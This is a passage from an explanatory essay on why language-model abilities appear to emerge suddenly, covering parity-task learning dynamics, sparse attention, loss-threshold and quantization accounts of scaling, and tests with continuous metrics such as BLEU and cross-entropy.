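The value of B² means that the network learned 22 times more slowly than a model with ready-made skill functions. The product model gives the approximate shape of the curve and the relative timing of the skills, but it doesn't explain this constant, which accounts for most of the actual training time.

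They also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3 and most other language models, on five parity tasks with an α of 0.9. They defined a skill's onset as the moment R reaches 5% of its target. Across five runs, onset time was proportional to k^(α+1), so the fifth skill took about 21 times as long to appear as the first.

This agrees with both the product model and the one-parameter model. In both, R depends on frequency and time only through P·t, so a skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to reach 5%. The two models differ in the shape of their curves, and enlarged plots of the transformer's skills show S-shaped rises.

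### What the model leaves out

The model's largest simplification is that it starts with the skill functions already in place. Because R(0) is positive, its output has the correct sign on every input before any training, whereas an untrained network gets about half the signs right. An output of 0.001 is far too small when the answer is 1, but it would count as correct if only the sign were scored. The model's plateau is the time it takes to amplify this correct but tiny output, while a real network also has to search for the relevant bits during its plateau. Nam and colleagues speculate that the search has similar dynamics, which would explain why one constant is enough.

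The trained network also takes longer than the model to finish learning a skill, because it needs several hidden neurons to compute a parity and these don't all grow at the same rate. In a small example with three bits and three hidden neurons, two neurons finish at about the same time and the third takes roughly twice as long. Adding their sigmoids gives a curve with a longer tail than any single one.

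The skills in the model are also independent, so learning one never helps or hinders another. Nam and colleagues suggest that differences in frequency produce a similar separation in real networks, because the network finishes learning a common skill before it starts on a rarer one. The separation is weaker between rarer skills. With S = 1, R(0) = 0.001 and α = 0.6, the first skill reaches 95% before the second reaches 5%, but the third starts before the second has finished. Keeping later skills apart requires a much smaller R(0). Many language skills also depend on each other in ways that parity tasks don't, and Nam and colleagues leave tests on language to future work.

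Nor can the model produce the delay seen in grokking, because the same R determines the error on training examples and on new ones.

### Learning where to look

A transformer's attention layers determine how much each input token contributes to a result. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) found a feedback loop in these layers that resembles the one between a and b. In their task, the input is a sequence of random vectors, and the correct output depends only on the last one. Their simplified model has to learn how much attention to give each position and which weights turn the last vector into the answer.

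Attention starts out evenly spread over 512 positions, so the last vector gets only about 0.2% of it. The weights therefore receive a very weak signal and learn slowly, while attention receives no useful signal until the weights have begun to improve. After that, improvement in either one strengthens the signal for the other. As a result, the squared error stays almost flat and then drops sharply.

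The wait has a different cause here than in the product model. It is long because the relevant vector has to compete with 511 others. The model can learn even if its weights start at exactly zero, because some of the signal gets through from the beginning.

Zucchet and colleagues derived that the plateau's duration should be roughly proportional to the sequence length and to the square root of the number of dimensions in each vector. In simulations of the simplified model, the exponents were 0.99 for sequence length and 0.49 for dimensions, close to the predicted 1 and 0.5. A small two-layer transformer with standard attention still had a sharp drop, but its exponents were 0.80 and 1.29. The mechanism seems to carry over to more realistic networks, but the exact formula doesn't.

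The simplified model left its plateau in about half the time when the relevant vector appeared twice in a sequence instead of once. How suddenly a network acquires a skill may therefore depend on how the training data present it.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. A one-layer transformer learned parity problems in a series of sudden drops in loss, but when they biased its attention towards the relevant bits, it learned the whole task almost immediately. This supports the idea that most of the wait is spent finding the relevant inputs, which the product model accounts for only through its fitted constant.

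### From squared error to cross-entropy

The logistic solution holds only for squared error, but language models train on cross-entropy loss. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) analyzes how a two-layer linear network learns under cross-entropy. This loss uses the softmax, which turns the network's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Raising one probability lowers the others, so the modes affect each other and no longer follow independent sigmoids.

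Garrod and colleagues show that the two kinds of training behave alike while the weights are small. This gives some support to the dynamics account, because the plateau occurs during that period. Later the two diverge, and learning under cross-entropy slows exponentially as the scores grow.

A simplified calculation, which is not in their paper, shows what this could do to p. Suppose the score of the correct option is a product ab with equal factors that starts at 0.001, and the scores of all the wrong options stay at 0. Time is again in units of 1/(2ηP), and progress runs from chance to a p of 1:

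| Number of options | 2 | 10 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to halfway | 15.5 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| Time from 10% to 90% | 13.1 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

With two options, the rise takes almost as long as the wait, because the gradient shrinks as p approaches 1. With ten options, as when predicting one digit of a sum, the rise takes about half as long as the wait, which is close to the squared-error result. With 50,000 options, a realistic vocabulary size for a language model, p stays near zero until the correct option's score is large, then climbs very quickly.

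Some of the sharpness in the last column comes from converting scores into probabilities, so a continuous measure such as p can exaggerate a jump. The conversion isn't the only cause, because the cross-entropy loss on the correct token also stays above 90% of its initial value until time 7, then falls below 10% within another 2.3 units of time. These figures assume that every wrong option keeps the same score, whereas a real model would soon learn to rule out most of them.

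Experiments also suggest that learning is still sudden with a different loss function. According to Nam and colleagues, Michaud and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on multitask sparse parity using cross-entropy, and the loss on each task still dropped sharply after a period with no noticeable improvement.

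## The loss-threshold account: abilities that start below a certain pre-training loss

Model size is a poor guide to ability when developers vary the amount of training text. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beats the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-option exam questions, even though LLaMA was trained with less compute. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore plotted test scores against the pre-training loss L instead of size in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. Scores on some tests stayed at chance until L fell to a particular value, which was the same for models of different sizes.

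### Equal loss, equal scores

Du and colleagues trained all their models on the same mixture of text, four parts English to one part Chinese, with the same architecture and the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). They followed models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters over 3, 3 and 2.5 trillion tokens, and tested a saved copy, or checkpoint, about every 43 billion tokens. They used 12 benchmarks:

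| Task | English | Chinese | Scores improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering trivia questions from memory | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | from the start |
| Choosing the likeliest next event | HellaSwag | ClozeT | from the start |
| Answering questions about a given text | RACE | C3 | from the start |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | from the start |
| Exam questions | MMLU | C-Eval | below a loss of about 2.2 |
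| Maths word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K-Chinese | below a loss of about 2.2 |

Chance accuracy is 25% on the two exam sets and practically zero on the word problems, where the model writes its own answer. A loss of 2.2 means the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 0.11.

Checkpoints with the same loss scored about the same on all 12 benchmarks, whichever model they came from. This is surprising because the training text contains few exam questions. When Du and colleagues plotted the scores against compute instead, the three models followed separate curves on most tasks.

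A checkpoint from the middle of a run differs slightly from a finished model, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. To check that this didn't matter, Du and colleagues trained another 28 models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. Each had a learning-rate schedule fitted to its amount of data. These models also followed a single curve on each task, but all of them stayed close to chance on the exams and word problems. The evidence below a loss of 2.2 therefore comes from only three training runs.

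Results from other groups' models support the link between loss and scores. LLaMA models of different sizes mostly fall on the same curve, apart from the largest one early in its training. The models in Pythia, an open family with published checkpoints, mostly do too. But these models can't be used to test the threshold, because even the largest Pythia model never beats chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta didn't publish LLaMA's mid-training scores on either benchmark. Du and colleagues found similar turning points in their own three models on three BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent.

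### From a loss threshold to a model size

Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that models with a higher pre-training loss lack and models with a lower loss have. If L* is the threshold and f is a function that rises as L falls, then

score above chance = f(L) if L < L*, and 0 otherwise

Like the definition by Wei and colleagues, this leaves out sharpness, since f can start from zero and rise as slowly as it likes.

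The threshold can be converted into a model size. For a fixed amount of training text, a slightly fuller version of the scaling law is

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^β

where L∞ is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model, and N₀ is a constant. The ability appears at the size N* where L(N*) = L*, so

(N₀/N*)^β = L* − L∞

N* = N₀ · (L* − L∞)^(−1/β)

Suppose N₀ is 1 billion, β is 0.3, L∞ is 1.7 and L* is 2.2. Then N* is about 10 billion parameters. If accuracy on a four-option test also rises by one point for every 0.01 that the loss falls below the threshold, these invented values give:

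| Parameters | 1B | 3B | 10B | 30B | 100B | 300B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss L | 2.70 | 2.42 | 2.20 | 2.06 | 1.95 | 1.88 |
| Accuracy (%) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 39 | 50 | 57 |

Accuracy stays at chance up to 10 billion parameters, then rises without a jump. On a logarithmic axis, the rise is steepest just after 10 billion. Anyone who tested only the 10-billion and 100-billion models would see accuracy go from chance to 50% in one step.

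The exponent −1/β makes N* very sensitive to the threshold. In this example, lowering L* from 2.2 to 2.1 raises N* from 10 to 21 billion. If L* is at or below L∞, no model of any size acquires the ability from that amount of text. More text lowers L∞ and therefore N*. A model with 1.5 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens could therefore pass a threshold that larger models with less training had not reached.

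A loss threshold makes some emergent abilities easier to predict. A developer could find the threshold by training a small model for a long time, then use the scaling law to estimate when a larger model will cross it. This only works for abilities the small model eventually acquires. Du and colleagues stress that the flat part of a curve can't be used to predict what comes after it, and that there may or may not be further thresholds at lower losses.

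### How flat is the flat part?

Du and colleagues write that scores climb gradually once the loss is below 2.2. The survey by Berti and colleagues overstates this result by describing it as abrupt improvement. Because the loss falls more and more slowly during training, a graph of scores against loss compresses the later part of a run and makes late gains look steeper. Scores that climb gradually on such a graph must climb even more gradually per token of training.

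The case for a threshold therefore depends on the flat part of the curve. It is strongest for MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. At 25% accuracy, its random error is about 0.4 percentage points, so a real improvement of one or two points should be visible. C-Eval has 1,346 questions and an error of 1.2 points, so a small early gain could go unnoticed. The onset also appeared under continuous measures on both sets.

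GSM8K is weaker evidence because each answer takes several steps and gets no partial credit. Under the metric account, scores would therefore stay near zero for a long stretch even while the model improves.

The published correlations suggest that this is what happened. Du and colleagues report rank correlations between loss and score, which equal −1 if every fall in loss brings a higher score. Scores that only fluctuate around chance are in random order, so a long flat stretch pulls the figure towards zero. On MMLU it is −0.80. On GSM8K it is −0.975, almost the same as the −0.977 for RACE, which improves from the start. Since the checkpoints were the same, GSM8K scores were probably creeping up well before the loss reached 2.2, but by too little to notice on the graph. (This interpretation is not in their paper.)

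### The same thresholds in a small recall task

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, looked for loss thresholds in small transformers with 212,000 to 10.7 million parameters. Their data are series of five-number vectors, and each series has its own fixed rotation or reflection that turns each vector into the next. The training sequences mix pieces of several series, with a label in front of each piece. When a label reappears, the model has to continue that series from where it stopped.

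To predict the first vector after a label returns, the model must remember which series the label belongs to. It can predict the second vector without the label, because the first vector shows which series has resumed. In a model with 2.4 million parameters, the error on the first vector stayed high for more than 10 million training examples and then fell sharply. The model learned to predict the second vector much earlier. Both predictions are scored by squared error, which has no cutoff that could have caused the sharp fall.

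Larger models learned both skills after fewer examples. But when Daniels and colleagues plotted the errors against pre-training loss, measured on new data, the sizes lined up. All four models began to improve on the second vector at a loss slightly above 0.1 and on the first at about 0.065. In another of their comparisons, the smallest model was an exception and learned to predict the first vector at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others. (These losses are squared errors too, so they can't be compared with 2.2.)

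This is good evidence that loss predicts ability better than model size does, and it shows that two abilities in the same model can have different thresholds. However, these models are trained partly on recall, so learning it directly lowers the loss, and some agreement between loss and ability is to be expected. This is much less of a concern with MMLU, because exam questions make up so little of a language model's training text.

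### What might begin at the threshold

A threshold doesn't explain why an ability starts at that loss. Du and colleagues suggest that exams and word problems start later because they are harder than the other tasks. That seems plausible, but it doesn't explain why four test sets in two languages, with different kinds of answers, all start at about the same loss.

The models may simply have had to learn the answer format. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) describes two ways of asking MMLU questions. In the standard format, the model sees four options labelled A to D and answers with a letter. In the cloze format, it sees only the question and has to continue with the text of the answer. A model that knew the answers but couldn't match them to letters would score 25% in the standard format. The choice of format matters, since *Models Know Models Best* (2026) reports much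 higher MMLU scores with letters than with cloze answers.

Daniels and colleagues found an onset of this kind in OLMo 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it two examples of translation between Spanish and English, with the languages labelled only X and Y. Its accuracy on the first token of a translation stayed low until about 50,000 training steps and then rose quickly. Accuracy on that token was much higher with the labels "Spanish" and "English", so the model could already begin a translation but failed to identify the task from the examples.

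Format can't be the whole explanation for the threshold at 2.2, though. RACE also consists of multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt, and scores on it improve from the start. GSM8K has no options to choose from, yet its visible rise begins at about the same loss as MMLU's. The format could still account for MMLU and C-Eval if their questions rely on the answer letters in a way that RACE's don't. A simple test would be to score the same checkpoints on MMLU in the cloze format. If accuracy rose from the start, that would mean the models had been learning the material before the threshold.

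Berti and colleagues describe another possible cause, from 2025 work by Gu and colleagues, who mixed a small collection of invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a certain model size, or a certain share of biographies in the mixture, models memorised almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, which training uses wherever it reduces the total loss most. In a small model, capacity goes to ordinary web text. As the model grows, additional capacity reduces the loss on web text by less, and at some point using the remaining capacity for the biographies reduces the total loss more.

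This would produce a real threshold with a clear cause. But the threshold would depend on how often the facts appear in the data, so we would expect different abilities to start at different losses. This mechanism therefore explains thresholds in general better than it explains the shared threshold at a loss of 2.2.

### Other tokenizers, data and architectures

The figure of 2.2 applies only to the models that Du and colleagues trained. Loss is averaged per token, so longer tokens give a higher loss. If two models predict the same text equally well, with a loss of 0.55 per character, the one whose tokens average four characters has a loss of 2.2 per token, and the one whose tokens average five has a loss of 2.75. Loss also depends on the training text, because repetitive text is easier to predict and gives a lower loss. Du and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest comparing models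 on a shared public text, with a correction for the tokenizer.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints in this way. They measured each model's loss on ordinary text and its loss on the correct answers to test questions, then changed one part of the training at a time. When trained on the same data, Llama models, which are transformers, and Mamba models, which have a quite different design, followed almost the same curve relating the two losses. Model size made no noticeable difference, and the tokenizer made little difference once they measured loss per byte of text. Changing the training data moved the curve a long way.

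Their results for two Mamba models of the same size, both with about 8 billion tokens of training, show how far. One trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the other on C4, a more general collection:

| Training data | Average loss on five text collections | Loss on correct MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 |
| C4 | 3.61 | 5.04 |

The two models have the same average loss on text, but the one trained with educational data is far better at predicting MMLU answers. A loss threshold from one dataset is therefore of little use in judging a model trained on different data.

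The study doesn't show whether accuracy starts to rise at the same loss in different architectures, because it measures the loss on correct answers instead. One Mamba model never scored above chance on a set of difficult science questions, yet its loss on the correct answers kept falling smoothly.

More recent work has found exceptions even where the data were not the obvious cause. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a transformer with 64 wide layers and one with 256 narrow layers. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on the tests. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small during training. Some had similar pre-training losses but different test results. *Nexus* (2026) presents a training method that improves test results while leaving the pre-training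 loss nearly unchanged.

The evidence is mixed for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that adding parameters kept lowering the pre-training loss, but beyond a certain size the models got worse at mathematical reasoning. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found a close link between loss and test results regardless of how few parameters were active. The two papers used different tasks, so the mismatch between loss and performance may be limited to certain kinds of reasoning.

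Changing the data late in training can reverse the relationship between loss and test scores. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose test scores rose as its loss fell during the first stage of training. In the second stage, the developers tried three configurations, and the one with the lowest final loss had the worst scores. They suspect that the new data didn't match the tests.

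An experiment by Elhady and colleagues, summarised by Berti and colleagues, is the most direct challenge to the loss-threshold account. They continued training two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, one on Basque text alone and the other on Basque text with 20% English mixed in. Both copies reached almost the same loss on Basque, but only the one trained with some English improved suddenly on Basque test questions, by eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000. Training without English had quickly damaged the other copy's ability to learn from examples in a prompt, and this damage didn't show up in its loss on Basque text.

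The experiment shows that two models can have the same loss on a language while only one of them acquires an ability in it. Berti and colleagues go too far in saying that this directly contradicts Du and colleagues, who claim equal ability at equal loss only for a fixed body of training text, because the text differed here. The rule seems reliable for models with the same data and similar designs, but relying on it elsewhere would be risky.

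### A threshold that fits either rival

The loss-threshold account conflicts less with the other two accounts than its name suggests, because each of them can produce the same curves. On the metric account, if the per-token probability p on a task depends on the pre-training loss L in the same way at every model size, then so does any score calculated from p, and exact match starts to rise visibly at about the same loss in every model. Exact match would curve upward smoothly, with no exact threshold. The GSM8K results fit this well, but the MMLU results fit less easily because MMLU is multiple-choice.

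The dynamics account can also explain the link between loss and ability. In the product model by Nam and colleagues, the strength of every skill and the total loss both depend on the learning rate multiplied by training time. Two networks that differ only in how fast they learn therefore pass through the same stages and have the same skills at the same loss. For example, the most common of the five parity tasks made up 59% of inputs, so a network that has learned only that task still has 41% of its initial loss, however long it trained. If larger language models mainly learn faster, their scores should fall on the same curve as those of smaller models when plotted against loss. This would no longer hold if the smaller model lacked the capacity to learn the skill.

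In the product model, performance on a single skill would rise along a sigmoid and level off, but MMLU scores keep climbing gradually. On this account, MMLU must therefore combine many skills or facts that models learn at different losses, all below 2.2.

Both explanations allow accuracy to stay flat and then rise at the same loss in every model, so curves of accuracy against loss are not enough to distinguish them. That requires measuring p while accuracy is still flat.

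## Does a smooth total loss mean that each skill is learned smoothly?

The metric account has to assume that the per-token probability p on a task rises smoothly as models grow, because the scaling laws that Schaeffer and colleagues cite describe only the pre-training loss L, which is an average. An average can fall smoothly even if each of its parts drops in a single step.

Suppose one token in a million belongs to a three-digit sum, and a model suddenly cuts its loss on those tokens from 3 to 0. L then falls by 0.000003, too little to see on a graph. If the model learns thousands of skills this abruptly at different times, L falls in tiny steps that together look like a smooth curve.

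### A list of skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this possibility into a theory. They assume that predicting text depends on a long list of separate skills, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or a procedure such as addition. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most useful skills first. The share of tokens that depend on the k-th skill follows a power law:

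P_k = A · k^−(α+1)

where α is the frequency exponent and A makes the shares add up to 1.

In the simplest version, each token depends on only one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on its tokens by a fixed amount. The loss that a model could still remove is then proportional to the total share of the skills it lacks. After the first n skills, this is

P_(n+1) + P_(n+2) + … ≈ (A/α) · n^−α

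So the loss falls as a power of the number of skills, even though every skill arrives all at once.

Michaud and colleagues derive a scaling law from the number of skills, n, that a model learns. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size N, and the size exponent β equals α. If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, n grows with training time T as T^(1/(α+1)), and the loss falls as T^(−α/(α+1)). The same exponent applies to the amount of data if each skill requires a fixed number of examples.

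The theory also allows for both sudden and gradual improvement in test scores. A score jumps if the test depends on one skill, or on several that are close together in the list, and improves gradually if the skills are spread out.

### Adding up the sigmoids

The product model by Nam and colleagues doesn't have to assume this link between learning time and frequency, because it follows from the sigmoid for each skill's strength R. The total loss is the sum of the skills' squared errors, weighted by frequency:

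L(T) = (S²/2) · Σ P_k · (1 − R_k(T)/S)²

Nam and colleagues prove that this sum also falls as T^(−α/(α+1)), provided that the network is large enough and has enough data.

With an α of 0.6, the exponent is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375, so ten times as much training cuts the loss by 58%. The following values assume an endless list of skills and, for simplicity, treat each arrival as instantaneous:

| Skill | 1st | 10th | 100th | 1,000th |
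|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | 44% | 1.1% | 0.028% | 0.0007% |
| Arrival time (1st skill = 1) | 1 | 40 | 1,600 | 63,000 |
| Loss left after its arrival | 56% | 18% | 4.6% | 1.2% |

Learning the k-th skill removes about α/k of the remaining loss. This is 6% for the 10th skill and 0.6% for the 100th, so the later steps soon become too small to see.

The sigmoids also overlap. With S = 1 and a starting strength of 0.001, about 40 skills are between 10% and 90% of their target when the 100th reaches 50%. A graph of the total loss would not show their individual rises.

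Nam and colleagues derive two more exponents. When model size is the limit, the loss falls as N^−α, as in the quantization model. When compute is the limit, which they define as N times T, it is best to train just long enough to learn the last skill that fits into the model. The loss then falls with an exponent of α/(α+2), or 0.23 in this example.

### Tests on parity tasks

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on 500 parity tasks with an α of 0.4. Loss on individual tasks dropped suddenly, at different times for different tasks, while the total loss fell along a smooth power law.

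The predicted exponents were less accurate. The one for training steps was 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45. The model learned rare tasks sooner than expected, with learning time proportional to P^−0.81 instead of P^−1. This alone would raise the exponent only to about 0.35, so something else must also have made the loss fall faster.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 parity tasks with two relevant bits each. The drop in the total loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop on a typical task, so the average hid how abruptly the network learned individual tasks. The loss was cross-entropy, so the sharp drops on individual tasks didn't come from a thresholded score.

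In an experiment that combined skills, the answer was 0 only if two separate parities were both 1. A network that has learned only one of the parities can determine the answer half the time and has to guess otherwise, so its loss averages half a bit. One task's loss paused near half a bit before falling the rest of the way. A task that needs many skills would have many such steps, and its curve could look gradual.

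The arrival times in the table depend on how the network is trained. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn. They used Adam, a common optimizer that rescales each parameter's update, whereas the product model assumes plain gradient descent.

They explain the result with an extreme case, an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient. The common skill determines almost every sign until the network has learned it. The rare skill then gets full-size updates, so the network takes about twice as long to learn it as the common skill, however rare it is. In their simplified model, Adam falls between this case and plain gradient descent. The factors of 40 and 1,600 could therefore be far too large for a real language model, although the small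 transformer that Nam and colleagues trained on parity tasks showed delays proportional to rarity.

### Tokens and clusters in Pythia

Michaud and colleagues looked for evidence in real language models by recording the loss of each of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of text. The models had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens into vectors and back.

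The loss dropped abruptly between one model size and the next on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues use terms from genetics to describe this difference, calling a token monogenic if it depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on many.

The abrupt drops are weak evidence that individual skills are learned abruptly. Michaud and colleagues picked out extreme cases to publish, and with 10 million tokens some curves will look abrupt by chance. They also trained each model size only once. They acknowledge that noise could explain the drops and suggest averaging over several random seeds.

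The gradual curves pose a different problem, because the theory can fit any of them by adding more skills. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete, and they accept that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also tries to identify individual skills. If a model relies on the same parameters to predict two tokens, the gradients of its loss on those tokens should point in similar directions. The paper takes 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted almost perfectly and sorts them into 400 clusters by the similarity of their gradients. Many clusters have a recognizable theme, such as continuing a numerical sequence. This suggests that the model has separate skills, but it can't show that they arrived suddenly, because all the gradients come from one finished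 model.

Cluster sizes offer a numerical test. Across the six smaller models, average loss fell with model size with an exponent of 0.083. If α is also 0.083, cluster size should be proportional to rank raised to the power −1.083. The measured exponent was −1.24, which Michaud and colleagues consider within the margin of error because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

That agreement means little. The power is −(α+1), so the clusters imply an α of 0.24, about three times the 0.083 obtained from the loss. The same method gave a power of about −1.1 on parity tasks where the true power was −1.4. With an α of 0.083, the exponent for training steps should be 0.077, but the measured values for Pythia were between 0.037 and 0.06.

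*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the clusters often don't match skills that people can interpret, and that the theory, like the product model, usually treats skills as independent.

Some recent papers build on the theory without testing it. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why a more expressive architecture should scale better, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a joint scaling law for parameters and data.

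### Sudden changes beneath a smooth loss

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tested this more directly on ordinary text in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They tracked a 40-million-parameter model as it trained on English Wikipedia and grouped tokens whose losses changed in similar ways. The loss curves for these groups were smooth, apart from some changes very early in training.

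They then split each change in a token's loss into contributions from different directions in which the parameters moved. The contributions from single directions did change suddenly for groups of tokens, and at different times for different groups. One group contained places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

The same method isolated carrying in a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. When Kangaslahti and colleagues grouped answer digits by their ordinary loss, the groups reflected the digits' positions, but no group was much more than half carries. When they grouped the digits along single directions instead, one group was 97% carries. Learning to carry therefore seems to be a partly separate event that doesn't show in the ordinary loss curves.

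It is less clear how sudden these events are. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and count it as hidden if this happens after the ordinary loss has levelled off. By this measure, 36% of the groups in the addition experiment had a hidden breakthrough. But every curve has a point where it accelerates most, so this count shows only that the changes came late. The evidence that they were also sharp is how the published curves look.

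There is also a bigger obstacle to using this study against the metric account. A token's p depends on its total loss, which sums the contributions from all directions, and this total was mostly smooth for ordinary text. A supporter of the metric account could therefore accept every result in the study and still maintain that p rises smoothly.

Minniti and colleagues recovered 13 candidate skills from the checkpoints of a small transformer that writes numbers as English words. Three skills gained almost all of their effect at the start of training, and the other ten gained theirs in separate periods between about 250 and 1,500 steps. However, number names follow a short set of rules, and Minniti and colleagues say they haven't tested their approach on natural language or large models.

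### Smooth skills add up to the same curve

The power law for the total loss doesn't depend on the sigmoid. Let g(u) be the share of a skill's error that remains when its frequency times the training time, P·T, equals u. For a sigmoid, g stays near 1 for a while and then drops. For the one-parameter model, which has no plateau, g falls from the start. As a share of its initial value, the total loss is the sum of P_k · g(P_k · T) over all skills. Replacing the sum with an integral and changing the variable from k to u gives

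L(T)/L(0) ≈ T^(−α/(α+1)) · A^(1/(α+1))/(α+1) · ∫ u^(−1/(α+1)) · g(u) du

The integral runs from zero to infinity and is just a number. The shape of the learning curve affects only this number, so it changes the height of the total curve but not the exponent. (This calculation is not in the papers by Michaud or Nam and their colleagues.)

The table compares the two shapes for an α of 0.6, with S = 1 and a starting strength of 0.001 for the sigmoids. Time is in multiples of the time that the most common skill takes to get halfway along its sigmoid:

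| Time | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss left if skills follow sigmoids (%) | 29 | 12 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Loss left if skills improve from the start (%) | 13 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

Both rows fall by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in time. We can't infer the shape from the curve's height either, because a learning rate about eight times as high would bring the first row down to the second.

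The quantization model therefore removes one reason to believe the metric account, but it isn't evidence that language models learn skills abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues mention it only briefly, as a theory in which emergent abilities "may be real under strong data assumptions". That description is fair, but their own account also assumes that p changes smoothly.

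## Does the jump remain under a continuous measure?

Total loss can fall smoothly whether individual skills arrive suddenly or gradually, so researchers have to look at individual tasks. The direct test is to take a task on which scores jump and rescore it with a continuous measure. The jump should disappear if the metric caused it and remain if the model learned the skill abruptly.

Several groups have run this test and got different results, partly because some continuous measures improve even when a model learns nothing about the answers.

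### Partial credit for written answers

Wei and colleagues tried a version of the test in an appendix to their 2022 paper, a year before the metric account appeared. They plotted every score that BIG-Bench provides for three of its tasks on which models write out their answers. These scores included BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give credit for partly correct answers. The jump appeared under every score, so they concluded that exact match can't fully explain it.

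BLEU, a measure from machine translation, calculates what share of the single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words in an answer also occur in the reference answer, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both answers in the same order. BLEURT is a neural network that predicts human ratings of similarity.

The trouble is that partial credit can still be a sharp score. Suppose a model gets each word right with probability q, independently of the others. A run of four words is then right with probability q⁴, and the geometric mean of q, q², q³ and q⁴ is q^2.5. This is a rough calculation that ignores BLEU's penalty for short answers and lucky matches elsewhere in the text:

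| Probability of each word, q | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate BLEU | 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

BLEU therefore behaves like exact match on an answer of two or three words, however long the real answer is. Schaeffer and colleagues also count a version of ROUGE-L among the nonlinear or discontinuous metrics. The same arithmetic makes that classification harder to justify, since ROUGE-L should be roughly proportional to q.

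But both scores work on whole words. One of the tasks that Wei and colleagues score with BLEU is transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, where a single wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. If a model gets each letter right 70% of the time, it gets a six-letter word right only 12% of the time, because the six probabilities multiply, and a word-level score gives no partial credit for the correct letters in a wrong word.

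This arithmetic doesn't apply to BLEURT, but nobody knows how its ratings relate to p, the probability of each correct token. Wei and colleagues couldn't classify one BIG-Bench task because its BLEURT scores were negative and they weren't sure why. Their appendix shows that these jumps remain under more lenient scoring, but not that they would remain under a score proportional to p.

### The loss on six tasks that jump

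In a better test from the same appendix, Wei and colleagues took six BIG-Bench tasks where the scores of Google's LaMDA models jump, three with written answers and three with multiple-choice answers, and plotted the cross-entropy loss on the correct answers. They reasoned that if the loss fell while the models still scored at chance, the smaller models were improving in a way the usual scores didn't show, and that if it stayed flat, they weren't improving.

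The loss fell on all six tasks, as a supporter of the metric account would expect. But on the three written tasks, the loss curve also had an "elbow", a bend at about the model size where the score jumped. Taken at face value, this means that p improves throughout and then starts to improve faster, which partly supports both accounts.

I wouldn't put much weight on the elbow, because only the largest two or three of LaMDA's 13 sizes are past the flat stretch. The top two also trained on 292 and 674 billion tokens, compared with 132 billion for each of the two sizes below them, which would steepen any curve plotted against model size.

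For the multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues also plotted the loss on the wrong options. It fell along with the loss on the right options, and the two separated only at the scale where accuracy rose.

The average losses on the correct and wrong options can both fall, even though the options' probabilities add up to 1. The proposed explanation is that smaller models give more extreme probabilities. On a two-option test, a model that picks an option at random and gives it a probability of 0.999 has a loss on the correct option of 0.001 half the time and 6.9 the other half, which averages 3.45. Its average loss on the wrong option is also 3.45. A model that always gives both options 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on each, which is 80% lower, although neither model identifies the correct option better than chance.

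### A better Brier score without any knowledge

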